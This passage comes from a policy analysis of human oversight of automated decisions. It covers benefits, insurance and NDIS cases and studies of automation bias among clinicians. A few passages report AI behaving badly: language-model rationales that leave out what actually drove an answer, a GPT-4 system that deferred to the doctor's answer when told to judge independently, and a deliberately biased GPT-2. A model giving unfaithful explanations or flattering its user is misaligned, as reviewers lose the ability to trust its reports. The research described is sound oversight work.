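The Universal Credit trial shows how difficult the test can be to apply. DWP staff are probably meaningfully involved in deciding whether a selected claim is correct, since they close most reviews without finding an error. But if no official looks at a name before the department contacts the claimant, there may be no human involvement in the selection itself. The legal question is then whether being selected affects a person as significantly as a legal decision would, and the Act does not settle this. The DWP could argue that selection only leads to a request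 for documents, but a claimant who fears losing her rent money might disagree.

The ICO has been revising its guidance to fit the new law. It has long held that a reviewer's involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. That would exclude a clerk who is only allowed to press "confirm", but it does not specify how much a reviewer has to know about the case.

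In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both Houses, considered what human involvement should require. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's finding that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

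The committee's standard is more demanding than the ICO's. An official who has full authority to overrule a model, but knows nothing about a claimant except the model's score, would probably not meet the standard. Taken literally, the standard could also exclude many careful reviewers, since almost anyone who sees a score first will be influenced by it to some degree. But the word "simply" allows for a reviewer who considers the score along with other evidence.

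Ministers could adopt this standard without a new Act, because the law already lets them make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The committee recommended that they use this power, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee also wanted a dedicated AI Bill and a statutory oversight body. It objected that the present law lets powerful developers pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. The ICO was less critical and told the committee that the challenges for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

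The government has since replied. It made no commitment to a bill or an oversight body and will keep the existing framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. For now, a British claimant arguing that an official's involvement was not meaningful has a short definition in the Act, the ICO's guidance and a committee's opinion to rely on.

### American rules that name who must decide

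The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22. Apart from laws on AI therapy, some states have regulated particular decisions, and a few of these rules specify who must make the decision.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review a case before the insurer refuses to pay for care on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. An early version of the bill restricted AI by name, but the final version doesn't mention it, so the rule applies equally to recommendations from a machine-learning model, a checklist or a colleague.

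California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly covers insurers' use of AI. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer that uses AI must ensure the tool considers the patient's own medical history and circumstances and does not rely only on group data. Someone who denies coverage for hospital treatment of severe depression should therefore have some knowledge of the condition.

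Both laws allow software to help approve a treatment quickly but require a doctor or similar professional for a refusal. Nowak's rule for humanitarian aid is similarly one-sided. This makes the laws easier to enforce than Article 14, because an inspector can see from the file whether a qualified person signed the denial.

However, a signature is weak evidence that the signer considered the case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona now requires doctors to review cases individually. A doctor working at that speed would hardly be doing so, but an inspector would need the time records to find out. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to the health plans that many large American employers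 fund themselves, so many patients have no such protection.

### What an inspector could check on site

Until December 2027, an inspector visiting a school or benefits office in the EU would have to rely mainly on the GDPR. But much of the evidence is the same under the AI Act, and a British or American inspector could use most of it too.

AESIA recommends that the deployer record how much autonomy the system has and what procedure staff follow at that level, and that the provider supply manuals on how to interpret and stop the system. The inspector might begin by comparing these documents with what happens in the office. If the procedure names a senior caseworker as the reviewer but a temporary clerk clears the queue on Fridays, the deployer has not assigned the oversight it describes.

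The logs should show both what the system proposed and what the person finally decided, as AESIA also recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts look at the times of decisions for signs of poor attention. An official who closes 140 cases in a seven-hour day spends an average of three minutes on each. This may be plenty for a simple renewal, so the inspector should check how quickly staff dealt with the long and complicated files.

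The inspector can also watch a reviewer try to reject an output. The software may require two extra forms and a manager's approval, or it may have no button for rejecting outputs. The inspector can ask who is allowed to stop the system and how the office would work the next morning if someone did. She can also choose ten recent decisions and ask what the reviewer knew about each person that the score did not already reflect. If the answer is usually "nothing", the SCHUFA ruling and the British test both become relevant.

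Training records may show only that staff attended a course. Testing staff is more informative, and AESIA suggests a test mode that inserts deliberate errors, such as an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, to see whether the official notices. An inspector could ask for the results and ask what the deployer did about people who missed the errors.

An inspector is unlikely to prove that automation bias caused a particular wrong decision. Psychologists normally need many decisions to establish a bias, and sometimes nobody can say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider sees a sign of unfairness when the selection rate for women is below 80 per cent of the rate for men. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75 per cent, but a reviewer could reasonably decide that the selection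 was fair. An inspector who disagreed would still not have shown that the reviewer had deferred to the system.

The working conditions are easier to establish. An inspector can find that a caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, without knowing whether any single decision was wrong, if the caseworker had forty seconds for a thirty-page file, could see only the score and needed permission to disagree with it.

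## Presenting the system's output to the reviewer

A caseworker with enough time and full authority may still decide badly because of what the screen shows her and when. Nadia's coordinator could open a file and read "no place needed", see only that the software has raised no concern, or see the child's recent reading results with no score. The software could also hide its output until she has formed a view, add a figure for how reliable the output is, or attach reasons. Providers usually make these choices when they design the product, so a deployer that wants something different should ask before it buys.

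### What wrong advice does to experts

The display would matter little if experts could ignore bad advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they can, with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. They decided five scenarios alone and saw a recommendation in the other twelve, presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated the options for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

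The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 alone and 0.356 with the recommendations, although anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The average fell to 0.299 when the recommendation was wrong. When it was right, the average was 0.384, not significantly better than working alone. The clinicians felt about equally confident throughout, so asking them how sure they were would not have shown a deployer that the recommendations weren't helping. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed 5 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. Greater familiarity was also associated with more confidence and slightly lower scores.

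The low scores may be due as much to the marking as to the clinicians. All five specialists came from the northeastern United States. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) adds that the choice of an antidepressant depends partly on which side effects a patient will tolerate and what she can afford, so a "wrong" drug may be a sensible choice. These problems matter less for the comparison between right and wrong advice, because the same ratings applied to both.

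The clinicians took part in August 2019, before ChatGPT was released. A newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar effect with ChatGPT, a large language model. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions and the other received suggestions with serious planted errors. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group given the errors reasoned significantly worse. The course and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT did not prevent this. Because the comparison group received error-free suggestions, the trial shows how the errors affected the physicians' reasoning, but not whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

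Experience seems to help reviewers resist wrong suggestions, though not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

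All these experiments involved clinicians and prepared cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks, not conversations with patients. A teacher who has known a child for a year has much more information for questioning a wrong score than a doctor reading a paragraph about a stranger, while a benefits official working only from a file may have less.

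### Judging first or seeing the output first

Once a reviewer has seen a child's score, she cannot easily judge the child independently of it. If she writes down her own view first, she can compare it with the score. The deployer also gets a record of how often the score changed her mind, and in which direction.

The argument for showing the output first is that it may be better than the reviewer's own view, and people can be slow to abandon an answer they have already given. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them early but hardly helped once the doctors had a hypothesis.

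Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders directly. They asked 70 American doctors to work through difficult cases drawn from real patients, using a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors who used the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who used it second scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that used the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher than the group that used it second.

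This is good evidence for showing a strong system's output early, but weak evidence about which order helps people catch its errors. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so being swayed by it usually helped. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the trial had few wrong outputs for people to catch.

The doctors also seemed to influence the system. Those who answered before consulting it pasted their answers in along with the case. Although the system was instructed to analyse the case independently, its analysis seemed to lean towards the doctor's answer. A deployer that wants an independent second opinion should have the system produce its output before it receives the reviewer's answer.

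Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output offers only limited protection against following its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. No group saw the system's answer first, and physicians in such a group might have followed its errors even more often.

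### Recommendation, flag or bare information

Software can recommend an action to a reviewer, flag a concern, or only present facts. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two. The study recruited 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were instructed to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

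Some participants decided without AI. The rest saw advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to produce the bias. The advice came as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag version showed nothing when the model would have recommended medical help.

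Without AI, participants did not detectably treat the men differently by race or religion. The table shows the odds ratios with the biased model, where 1 means no difference. All the ratios for recommendations differ significantly from 1, but none of the ratios for flags do.

| Odds of calling the police | Clinicians, recommendation | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, recommendation | Non-experts, flag |
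|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white man | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Muslim man compared with religion not mentioned | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Model pointed to the police compared with medical help | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1.54 is substantial. If clinicians called the police for 30 per cent of white men (an invented figure), they would do so for about 40 per cent of African-American men in the same situation.

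Judging by the last row, the flags did less harm because people took very little notice of them. This helps only when the model is wrong. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Non-experts showed no significant response to flags from either model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because that model pointed to the police implausibly often. If so, they might have missed a subtler bias.

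Adam and colleagues also accept that they may have underestimated people's own prejudice, because they stated each man's race and religion in writing. A name, an accent or a photograph might have provoked more biased decisions. The uncertainty ranges for clinicians' treatment of African-American men also overlap considerably (1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags). Flags fairly clearly had less influence than recommendations, but it is less clear how much they reduced the racial disparity. The experiment took place in 2021 and used GPT-2. Current models are far stronger, so people may have better reason to follow their advice.

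A deployer with good evidence that its system outperforms its staff would lose some of that advantage by switching to flags. Without that evidence, flags are the safer choice, provided that staff know what it means when a case isn't flagged. In the school screening example, a system set at threshold A misses one in five at-risk pupils, so a counsellor should not assume that an unflagged pupil is safe.

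A list of options can be harder to resist than a single recommendation, even though it may seem less directive. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with different kinds of output from GPT-4. When the model gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists followed it in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. When the model listed five diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they chose it in 63 to 80 per cent. A list of five can look complete, which may discourage people from considering anything else. But the model's errors in the two formats were not always about the same patients, so differences between cases may explain some of the gap. The system that helped doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also listed five diagnoses.

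Software that gives only information might show a Universal Credit reviewer that the rent on the claim differs from the rent on the tenancy agreement. She can check this in a minute, and the software does not suggest a conclusion. But the choice of facts can still influence her, especially if the software shows only facts that count against the claimant. To avoid a similar problem in their experiment, Chanda and colleagues had a model highlight the relevant sentences in each source without giving it the system's answer, so that the highlighting could not favour that answer. Bare information is less useful when a prediction draws on hundreds of small details, because no short list of facts can convey them.

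### Showing uncertainty

Nadia's score of 22 looks as reliable as the score of a child whose full records the school holds. A reviewer who could see which scores were uncertain would know where to spend her time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with twelve people who had experience of marking university tests. The markers had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Three of the four groups later asked to see how certain the system was. One marker wanted to start with the answers where the AI had the lowest confidence, "where they need me most".

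Showing reviewers how certain the system is helps only if the stated certainty tends to be lower when the output is wrong. Ideally it is also *calibrated*, which means that about 80 per cent of the outputs marked "80 per cent certain" are right. In the antidepressant experiment, every top recommendation, right or wrong, came with a predicted chance of 70 to 80 per cent that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months, so clinicians could not tell from the figures which recommendations were wrong. Deployers should also check calibration for each group separately, because the stated figures can be less accurate for some groups than for others, as they were in Wisconsin.

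Better models do not solve the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that when most of a model's answers are accurate, people may accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

A randomised trial offers some evidence that a warning can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

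The gain could be anything from slight to large. The trial cannot show which cue helped, because the physicians saw both together. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes would be. Models trained on similar material can share a misconception, so all three might rate a wrong answer highly and produce a green light.

Reviewers may also stop checking cases that have a green light. Suppose ten of a hundred outputs are wrong and eight of those ten carry a warning. A reviewer who reads only the cases with a warning will miss the other two errors, which may be the hardest to spot. She should therefore also read a random sample of the green cases.

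Sometimes a plainer label is enough to prevent a misreading. In Wisconsin, a counsellor saw a pupil labelled "high risk", although well over half the pupils with that label graduated on time. That proportion would have been more informative about the pupil and harder to mistake for a verdict.

### Attaching an explanation

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, as many people expect. They showed some recommendations with no explanation and others with one of three kinds. A placebo explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third kind gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia. The table gives the average scores.

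| What the clinician saw | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation, and this was the only combination significantly worse than the 0.357 they scored alone. The experiment suggests that a deployer cannot rely on explanations to protect reviewers from wrong advice. It does not establish that feature-based explanations are dangerous, because it did not show that the explanation types differed significantly from one another, or that any of them was worse than no explanation.

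McCradden suggests why the feature-based kind might be especially persuasive. Clinicians combine medical evidence with facts about the individual, so a model that lists such facts may appear to take the whole patient into account, when it only predicts whether she will stop taking the drug. This is plausible, but the difference it explains may be due to chance.

Other experiments have found that explanations do not undo the effect of wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer did no better after reading the model's reasoning.

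Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning towards a diagnosis were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong.

Their figures do not fit this account very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps (30 per cent) as without them (25 to 31 per cent), and were somewhat more willing to follow correct ones with the steps. They followed correct diagnoses in 94 per cent of cases when the steps contained an error and 91 per cent when the steps were also correct, so they may not have been checking the steps closely. The model was also right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage of the steps remained after statistical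 adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong. The steps may simply have made the advice more convincing, which would have helped because four in five of the diagnoses were correct.

### When an explanation is easy to check

An explanation is most likely to help a reviewer catch errors when checking it is easier than doing the task herself. If marking software gives the explanation that a pupil's essay never mentions the control group, the teacher can search the essay. If the explanation is that the argument "lacks depth", she has to mark the essay again to check. Nadia's coordinator could quickly confirm that the child attends regularly and has no concerns on file, but to decide whether those facts justify a score of 22, she would need to know nearly as much as if she were judging Nadia's reading from scratch. *Cognitive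 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently.

References to sources seem to meet this standard, because a doctor can read the cited passage. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the references worked well when the system was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 77 per cent of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34 per cent if they did not. But when the system was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported the system's answer, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise.

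None of those passages could really have supported a wrong answer. Some may have been about the right disease or drug without establishing the point in question, and noticing the difference takes knowledge and attention. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages themselves. A doctor who already doubted his own answer may have rated the passage more generously and also been more ready to change his mind. Software could help by stating whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. Chanda and colleagues think this design is worth testing, along with several others.

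Even a well-written rationale from a language model may fail to describe what led to the answer, because the model produces it like any other text, by generating words that are likely to follow. Suppose a model recommends sending the police partly because a call summary says the man is Muslim. Its rationale might mention only that he was shouting and pacing. That could be true, yet the model might have recommended medical help for a man who behaved the same way but was not described as Muslim. Asking the model to reason before it answers does not solve this, since the answer may still depend on something the written steps leave out. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify its reasoning.

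A reviewer can still treat the rationale as an argument, checking whether the man was shouting and whether that suggests he might become violent. But the rationale isn't evidence that his religion made no difference. Showing that would require a test like the one on Nadia's missing notes, changing only his religion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that reviewers may trust fluent prose more than a bare score, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

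### Making reviewers think first

Software can require a reviewer to think before she finishes a review. It can hide the output until she has entered her own judgment, require her to name a fact that counts against the output, or make her confirm a specific piece of evidence before she changes her answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing the last of these. Without such steps, it is easiest for her to read the output, find it reasonable and press "confirm".

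Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who could use the AI from the start. This difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, all from the slower group, it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Excluding people afterwards makes the comparison less reliable, but an extra minute or so on a ten-minute case is believable.

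A psychiatrist who sees eight patients a day could spare 92 seconds for each, or about 12 minutes in total. A coordinator with 300 scores to check would need nearly eight hours at that rate, and 60 hours if she took as long over each child as those doctors took over a case. She would more likely type the same few words into every box, leaving the school with a record of independent judgments that nobody had made.

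The requirement is therefore best kept for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. If Nadia's school has a teacher hear each child read before refusing a place, the software could hide the low score until the teacher has recorded her view. If there are too many low scores to do this every time, the school could hide the score in 30 random cases and compare the teachers' judgments with the model's.

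Requiring reviewers to record a judgment before they see the system's score is of little use if they have nothing to base it on. An official who sees only a name and a reference number has to guess, and she would be right to abandon that guess once the score appears.

Asking for a decision on every case can also be the wrong design. In the marking workshops, two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it would have drawn them back into marking every test. They preferred to sort the answers and concentrate on the ones that needed attention, such as tests with full marks, tests with no marks, and tests that had narrowly failed. This is a sensible way to oversee hundreds of test marks, which a teacher can correct later, but it would be a poor way to oversee suicide-risk scores because patients outside the chosen groups might never be reviewed.

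## Giving the reviewer authority, time and skill

A well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who is not allowed to change the result or has no time to read the file. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if she meets four conditions. *Causal power* means she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help. *Self-control* means she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight.

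On this account, a reviewer with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the decisions she allows. If she also has the right intentions, she is effective. A reviewer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible, even if she signed the decision.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A deployer therefore can't use their conditions to determine when it has done enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a review fails, since training won't help a reviewer who isn't allowed to change anything. An inspector could turn them into questions to ask the reviewer.

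| Condition | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | What happened after you last changed an output? | "My manager changed it back." |
| Epistemic access | How would you notice if this output were wrong? | "The system would have flagged it." |
| Self-control | How closely were you still reading at four o'clock yesterday? | "By then I was just clearing the queue." |
| Fitting intentions | What does your manager praise you for? | "The number of cases I close." |

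### Authority to change the result

A reviewer can have an override button and still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such an override a "pseudo-option", and one of their examples is a workplace where, by default, nobody takes the human's actions into account. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, the EDPS reports, and advisers had no clear guidance on when to override.

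Paperwork can have a similar effect. If Nadia's coordinator can agree with a score in one click but has to file a report when she disagrees, she may accept a score she doubts. Sterz and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis rather than an experimental result, that this is most likely when a reviewer thinks she could not explain the override well. The school still has good reason to want explanations for overrides, because reviewers introduce errors as well as correct them. It could ask for a one-sentence reason whether she agrees or disagrees, or for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions.

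Managers also have to decide how to respond to a reviewer who overrides far more often than her colleagues. She may get the hardest cases, have noticed a fault in the model, or dislike computers. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. A manager can investigate by having someone else judge a sample of her overrides and a sample of decisions by a colleague who never overrides. The override rate alone should not count against either of them. The EDPS says that reviewers can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for doing so. This is a judgment rather than a measured finding, but the Polish case supports it.

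### Australia's computer-generated support plans

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) supports about 750,000 people. Its staff have used software to draft support plans, which they could then amend. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, December 2025) reported on an internal briefing about a new method. An assessor interviews the disabled person and enters the answers into a needs-assessment tool called I-CAN, which produces a budget. A director told staff that the budget was "not a recommendation". The official who approves the plan can accept the assessment or ask for a new one, but cannot change the budget.

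The power to ask for a new assessment lets the official correct wrong inputs, but not a wrong budget based on correct inputs. Suppose Tom has seizures, so someone must stay awake near him at night. The assessor records this correctly, but the tool allows too little money for it. A second assessment with the same answers should produce the same budget, so the official could get Tom a higher one only if somebody entered false answers. A manager also said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence, so the official might never learn that the budget was too low.

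Tom could not rely on an appeal either. According to legal advice described at the briefing, the Administrative Review Tribunal would no longer be able to change a plan itself, and could only order the agency to assess him again. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency's decisions, and the decision changed in 73 per cent of them. This is not the agency's overall error rate, because people appeal when they think a decision is wrong, but the figures suggest that an effective appeal matters to thousands of people a year.

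The agency told Lyons that the new method "is not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Two weeks later, it promised in a press release that "real people" would always approve plans, as quoted in Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. Both statements could be true of Tom's plan. Barrett asks a more useful question in *AI in the NDIS*: "Can a human being change the number?"

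The agency argues that the new method reduces human error, treats people more consistently and saves them the cost of collecting medical evidence. Consistency is a benefit, since discretion can favour people with articulate relatives. But a consistent formula also repeats its mistake for everyone in Tom's position. If officials could override the budget and had to record why, the agency could find such mistakes in the records and correct the formula.

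A bill to allow more automation followed in 2026. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) objected that the bill would let computers make decisions requiring discretion or evaluative judgment. Under the bill, only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision, and she could not delegate that power. They predicted a backlog at her office and pointed out that nothing obliged her to consider a request. They wanted ordinary officers to have the power to substitute a better decision.

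Their submission dates from 29 May and is not a reliable guide to the final law. The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July, and more changes followed in August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day. When a participant asks for an early plan reassessment, the agency now has 90 days just to decide whether to do one, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026).

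The new assessments were due to start in mid-2026 but will not take effect until 2027, according to *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a summary by Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' plans. In September 2026, Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* reported that the algorithm still lacked validation and approval from the TGA, which regulates medical devices. If the 2027 date holds, the agency has some months to decide what an official may do about a budget like Tom's.

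Australia's aged-care system shows how hard it can be to add an override later. A tool that became mandatory in November 2025 classifies older people for funding, and assessors cannot override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had deteriorated received a lower level of support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of people assessed. The Senate passed a bill requiring such tools to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July 2026.

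### Fitting the work to the staff

A reviewer with six working hours has an average of 15 minutes per case if she has 24 cases, and three minutes if she has 120. If four of the 24 cases take 45 minutes each, she has nine minutes for each of the other 20.

The EDPS advises organisations to allow enough time for review. It cites a 2017 paper on decision aids, mainly in aviation, which notes that time pressure can worsen automation bias. This is evidence that time matters, but it does not show how many minutes a benefits claim needs. A benefits office could estimate this by timing experienced staff as they decide typical claims without the system.

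Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check a claim. The system flags 120 claims a day, 12 of them wrongly, and stops each payment unless the office's only reviewer intervenes. Checking every flagged claim would take 30 hours of work a day. The office could fit the work to its staff in several ways.

| Approach | What happens each day | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | A higher threshold cuts the flags to 24, and she reads them all | The 96 claims no longer flagged, most of which contain an error |
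| More reviewers | Five reviewers read all 120 | Incorrect claims that the system never flagged |
| Random sampling | She reads 24 of the 120, chosen at random | 96 flagged claims, including nine or ten false alarms on average |
| Uncertain cases only | She reads the 24 flags the system is least sure of, which include, say, eight false alarms | 96 flagged claims, including four false alarms the system was confident about |

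Hiring four more people protects claimants best, but it may cost more than the system saves. If it does, the governing body should know before buying the system, because the expected savings may have depended on reviews too short to be useful.

Raising the threshold takes less staff time but shifts the errors onto other people. In the school screening example, one counsellor spending 15 minutes on each alert would need 24 working days under threshold A and fewer than seven under threshold B, but threshold B misses 20 more pupils at risk.

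Sampling is much better at measuring errors than at preventing them. In this example, the reviewer would find two or three false alarms a day, and after a month she might have enough to see what they have in common. Another nine or ten people a day would wrongly lose their payments without anyone reading their files. The EDPS warns that such people may have no immediate way to correct the error. It recommends drawing samples that represent different groups, and checking more closely where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

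Sending the uncertain cases to people makes better use of the reviewer's time, as long as the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The decision goes ahead automatically if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people restricted to the set have chosen more accurately. But the probability is an average over many cases, so most of the errors could still fall on one group of claimants. A person restricted to the set also can't choose the right answer when the set leaves it out.

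The reviewer could combine the last two approaches by reading the 18 least certain flags, plus six chosen at random from the rest to check the system's confidence. Under either approach, the office can't say that a person decides every case. If payments stop without anyone reading the file, the legal limits on solely automated decisions are likely to apply.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer can concentrate for six hours. Sterz and colleagues note that a normal person's mind will wander when oversight is dull enough, which they count as a loss of self-control. Faas and colleagues link self-control to stimulating work and some autonomy over how to do it, so a mixture of reviews and ordinary casework may be better than a whole day of approvals. The EDPS also calls for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, citing social media moderators who judge distressing material within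 seconds, often without counselling. The link between good conditions and better reviews rests mostly on judgment here, but moderators deserve decent conditions whether or not their accuracy improves.

### Training and keeping skills

The training that the EDPS recommends would first teach Nadia's coordinator how the model works and where it is weak, such as with children who have changed schools. She would study real outputs that were wrong, and practise rejecting outputs and correcting decisions. She would also learn which error does more harm, and what makes a decision good when there is no single right answer.

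The evidence is strongest for showing people the system's failures during training, which can reduce automation bias, according to research the EDPS cites. The rest of the list is sensible professional judgment. Training does not always remove the bias, as the ChatGPT trial with AI-trained physicians showed. Of the 16 influences on oversight that Sterz and colleagues list, training is the only one they expect to help with all four conditions. This may make training tempting to managers, because it is easier to arrange than smaller caseloads.

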